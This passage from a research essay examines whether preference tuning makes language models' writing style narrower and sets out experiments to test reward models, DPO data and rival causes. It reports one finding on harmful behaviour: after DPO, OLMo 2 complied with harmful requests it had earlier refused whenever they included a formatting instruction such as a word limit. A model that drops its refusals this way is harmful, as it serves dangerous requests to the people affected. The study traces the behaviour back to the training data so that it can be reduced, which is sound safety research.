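Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the improvement may be largely superficial. That is plausible for coding, where style control removes two thirds of the gain, and for mathematics, where it turns the gain into a loss. But style control removes only a quarter of the overall gain. The remaining 15 points could still partly reflect a preference for certain kinds of sentence, because style control mainly adjusts for layout and length.

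These studies show that people and reward models favor certain writing styles. Three kinds of test could link these preferences to a change in a language model's writing. The weakest is to compare the styles the reward model scores highly with the measured change. A stronger test is to predict the change from preference data before training. The strongest is to retrain the language model with only the reward or the labels changed.

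### Comparing the reward model's taste with the change in style

For this test, a researcher needs pairs of responses that differ only in style.

1. Choose about 20 stylistic features, such as participial clauses, contractions and lists.
2. For each feature, edit several hundred responses by the SFT checkpoint. Add the feature to some and remove it from others, keeping the content and length the same.
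3. Score the original and edited versions with the reward model, and calculate the average effect of the feature on the score.
4. Measure how much each feature's rate changed between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model, on a logarithmic scale.
5. Check whether the features with the largest effects on the score also changed the most, and in the same direction.

Both adding and removing features matters because a language model that makes the edits may leave traces of its own style. If it only added features, a reward model that gave those traces higher scores would appear to favor every feature. When it also removes features, the effect of the traces largely cancels out.

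This comparison concerns average style. To test for narrowing, a researcher can take 16 responses to each prompt from the SFT checkpoint, select the four that the reward model scores highest, and calculate the average Burrows' Delta between pairs of them. If the selected responses are consistently more alike than random sets of four, the reward favours a narrow range of styles. The test requires no training. The responses should be the same length, or a preference for long answers could look like a preference for one style.

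A DPO-tuned model's implicit reward is unsuitable for this test because it is defined using the tuned model itself. Unless training changed nothing, the tuned model's outputs always have a higher average implicit reward than those of the checkpoint it started from, so a match between the implicit reward and the change in style is almost guaranteed. The researcher should instead train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs and test that.

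Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, made a related comparison with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Checkpoints from each training stage wrote 1,389 very short stories. Each checkpoint also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers inferred its preference from the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B".

Post-training made the stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the tuned models' stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token for OLMo 2 and 24 to 25 per cent less surprising for Zephyr. But when the models judged which story was better, no tuned checkpoint's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point.

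This is evidence against a simple account in which a model learns to write predictably and to prefer predictable writing at the same time. But it doesn't rule out a small increase in that preference, which Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate could be up to 2.7 points for an average pair. In a reward model, a preference of 52.7 per cent would be enough to turn an even split between two styles into 75 to 25 when β is 0.1. Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested language models as judges, not the reward signals that had trained them.

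Even a close match between the styles a reward model scores highly and the change in a language model's style would only be a correlation. SFT examples and preference data often come from similar sources, so the reward model could score lists highly even if the lists in the language model's answers came mostly from SFT. Measuring the change from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model reduces this problem.

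### Predicting the change before training

Using preference data to predict style changes before training makes it harder to fit the prediction to a known result. This approach also works for DPO, which has no separate reward model to test. The simplest method is to count each feature in the preferred and rejected responses and predict that training will increase the features that are more common in the preferred ones.

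In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels applied the idea to the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The model's safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. For each preference pair, they compared the network's internal activity on the two responses and measured how far the difference pointed towards each value. Without any training, this measure predicted how values would change during DPO with a rank correlation of 0.741.

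However, most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, and Sun, Conmy and Engels think their method probably detected this single trait. Similarly, headings, bold text, nominalizations and long sentences may all become more common because answers became longer or more formal. A study of style should check whether its predictions still hold among responses of similar length and format.

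In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted how DPO would change a model's outputs, including their style. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the SFT and DPO data from Dolci, the dataset used to post-train Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to compare the activity of groups of related features on preferred and rejected responses. They then checked whether the same groups changed in the model's own outputs after DPO.

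The predictions were accurate across the whole dataset (R² = 0.90) but less accurate for changes limited to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). The dataset-wide analysis found patterns including formatting and an "assistant-y" tone.

These figures cover features of all kinds, so they don't show how well the method predicts style alone. The outputs also came from prompts in Dolci, so the accuracy might be lower on unfamiliar ones. The method predicts average changes, so researchers who want to predict narrowing would also have to estimate how often the SFT checkpoint uses each style, as the example of the rare style shows.

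### Retraining with different rewards or labels

The strongest test is to train the same SFT checkpoint twice, with the same prompts and settings, and change only the preference signal. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) describes an experiment that can serve as a template, on a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B after DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused certain harmful requests, but the DPO checkpoint complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

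The researchers used the model's internal activity to find the preference pairs most likely to have caused this behaviour. They then changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and compared the resulting model with one trained on the original data.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs, from Goodfire | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
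| Swap the preferred and rejected labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Swapping labels isolates the effect of preferences better than the other changes, because the model still trains on exactly the same texts. Removing a source model, as in the last row, changes both the preferences and the texts, so a resulting change in style could come from either.

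Goodfire measured behaviour, and Sun, Conmy and Engels measured values. Neither experiment shows that preference data narrows style. To test that, a researcher could train four DPO versions from one SFT checkpoint:

- The first version uses the original labels.
- The second swaps the labels of the pairs in which the preferred response is most like the final model's usual style.
- The third swaps the same number of labels at random, because any swap weakens the training signal.
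- The fourth assigns every label at random.

With random labels, preferred and rejected responses have the same style on average, so ideal DPO training would leave the model's style unchanged. If the within-model spread still fell as much as with the original labels, preferences would not be the cause. If only the targeted swaps preserved the spread, stylistic preferences would be a likely cause. Each version needs several training runs, because runs on identical data can differ.

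Bhalla and colleagues come closest to this experiment for style. They measured how often their Llama model used bold text, emojis, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes before and after DPO. They then repeated DPO with changes intended to stop the model from learning one of these habits. In one method, reward shaping, they subtracted a score for the habit from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$$

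where s measures how strongly the response shows the habit and λ sets the size of the correction. In another, they left out the tokens that carried the habit. These two methods were the most successful at returning the rates towards those of the SFT checkpoint, and they mostly preserved accuracy on other tasks.

This is good evidence that the preference signal caused part of the change in formatting. But the corrections were not very specific, since attempts to reduce one habit often reduced the others too. The researchers measured only average rates of layout and punctuation, so their results don't show whether the signal also affected function words or made responses to the same prompt more alike.

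In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues taught the model traits such as formality and cheerfulness by altering the data for 5 per cent of the prompts. This shows that a small amount of data can set a model's tone. They altered both the SFT and the DPO data, however, so the experiment doesn't show which stage matters more.

For models trained with a separate reward model, the equivalent test is to replace only it. The preference models of Bharadwaj and colleagues, before and after the correction for bias, would make a suitable pair. The researcher should compare the resulting language models at the same KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint, because a weaker reward also moves a model less. GX-Chen and colleagues have already made models' solutions more diverse, without losing quality, by raising the rewards of good but unlikely responses.

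### Rival explanations

Shared fine-tuning data could narrow a model's style before any preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini's study measured how surprising the stories were under the other model family's base model, and almost all of the fall in surprise came at SFT. For Zephyr's stories, surprise was 24.9 per cent below its original level after SFT and 24.0 per cent below it after DPO. A preference reward cannot explain the fall at SFT, because it happened before preference tuning.

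However, SFT does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more diverse than the target data, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring their diversity closer to that of the data in both cases. Fine-tuning on text from a few similar sources should therefore narrow style, while fine-tuning on varied human writing might widen it.

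Learning from the same teacher model can also make two models hard to tell apart, even without a reward model, as Sun, Yin and colleagues showed with ChatGPT dialogues. Preference data can transmit a teacher's style too, because other models often write the responses. An experiment that changes the preference labels but keeps the responses can therefore miss part of this effect.

Yun and colleagues found that the chat template can also reduce variety in generated text. Using the same template for the SFT and DPO checkpoints removes the difference in input, but DPO may still change how strongly a model responds to the template.

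The table suggests how to test each explanation separately. Several of them may be right at once.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Randomize the preference labels | Less narrowing between SFT and DPO |
| Fine-tuning data | Use SFT examples by a wider range of writers | More variety at the SFT checkpoint |
| Source models in preference data | Have other models write the pairs, with the same labelling rule | DPO moves style in a different direction |
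| Chat template | Give each checkpoint the same input with and without the template | More variety without the template |

### Olmo 3 as a hard case

Olmo 3 Instruct is useful for testing the claim that reward models make style uniform, because its training included preference tuning but no separate reward model built from human ratings. The way its developers constructed the preference pairs could still change its style.

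According to Geng and Lambert, only part of the preference data consists of pairs in which a larger model's response is labeled as preferred without a judge. For the other part, a language model judges responses from a pool of models. The developers deliberately included weak models in the pool and used the worst response as the rejected one, which increases the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses.

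The research behind the size-based pairs shows that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two sets of responses, even when imitating either set makes it worse. Geng and Lambert describe a student model that scored 76.0 per cent on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning it on responses by a model with 3 billion parameters lowered its score to 70.3 per cent, and fine-tuning it on responses by a model with 1 billion lowered it to 46.4 per cent. But training it using DPO, with the larger model's responses as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected, raised its score to 81.5 per cent.

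Something similar could happen to style. Suppose an SFT checkpoint uses 26 nominalizations per 1,000 words, the larger model that wrote the preferred responses uses 24, and the smaller model that wrote the rejected ones uses 20. Imitating the larger model would lower the checkpoint's rate towards 24, but DPO would tend to raise it above 26 because the preferred responses contain more nominalizations than the rejected ones. The tuned model could then write more densely than either model in its preference data, even though no one had judged that style to be better.

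If Olmo 3's style moves towards the larger model's, imitation is a plausible cause. If it moves in the direction that leads from the smaller model's style to the larger model's, even when this takes it further from both, the contrast in the preference pairs is a better explanation.

Some evidence already suggests that such pairs transmit unintended habits. Geng and Lambert list problems the developers encountered, including length bias and answers in which a model called itself ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Bhalla and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they used Olmo 3's preference data. Training on this data changed how a Llama model formatted its answers, even without a separate reward model, and altering the signal reversed part of that change.

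Human taste could still have an indirect influence, because developers usually tune the models that judge or write such responses on earlier annotators' preferences. To help trace this influence, a researcher could train one copy of Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on the size-based pairs and another on the same number of judged pairs, matched for prompt and length. If both copies lost variety and moved towards the same style, the judge's taste would be an unlikely explanation. If only the copy trained on judged pairs changed this way, the next step would be to have a different model judge the same texts.
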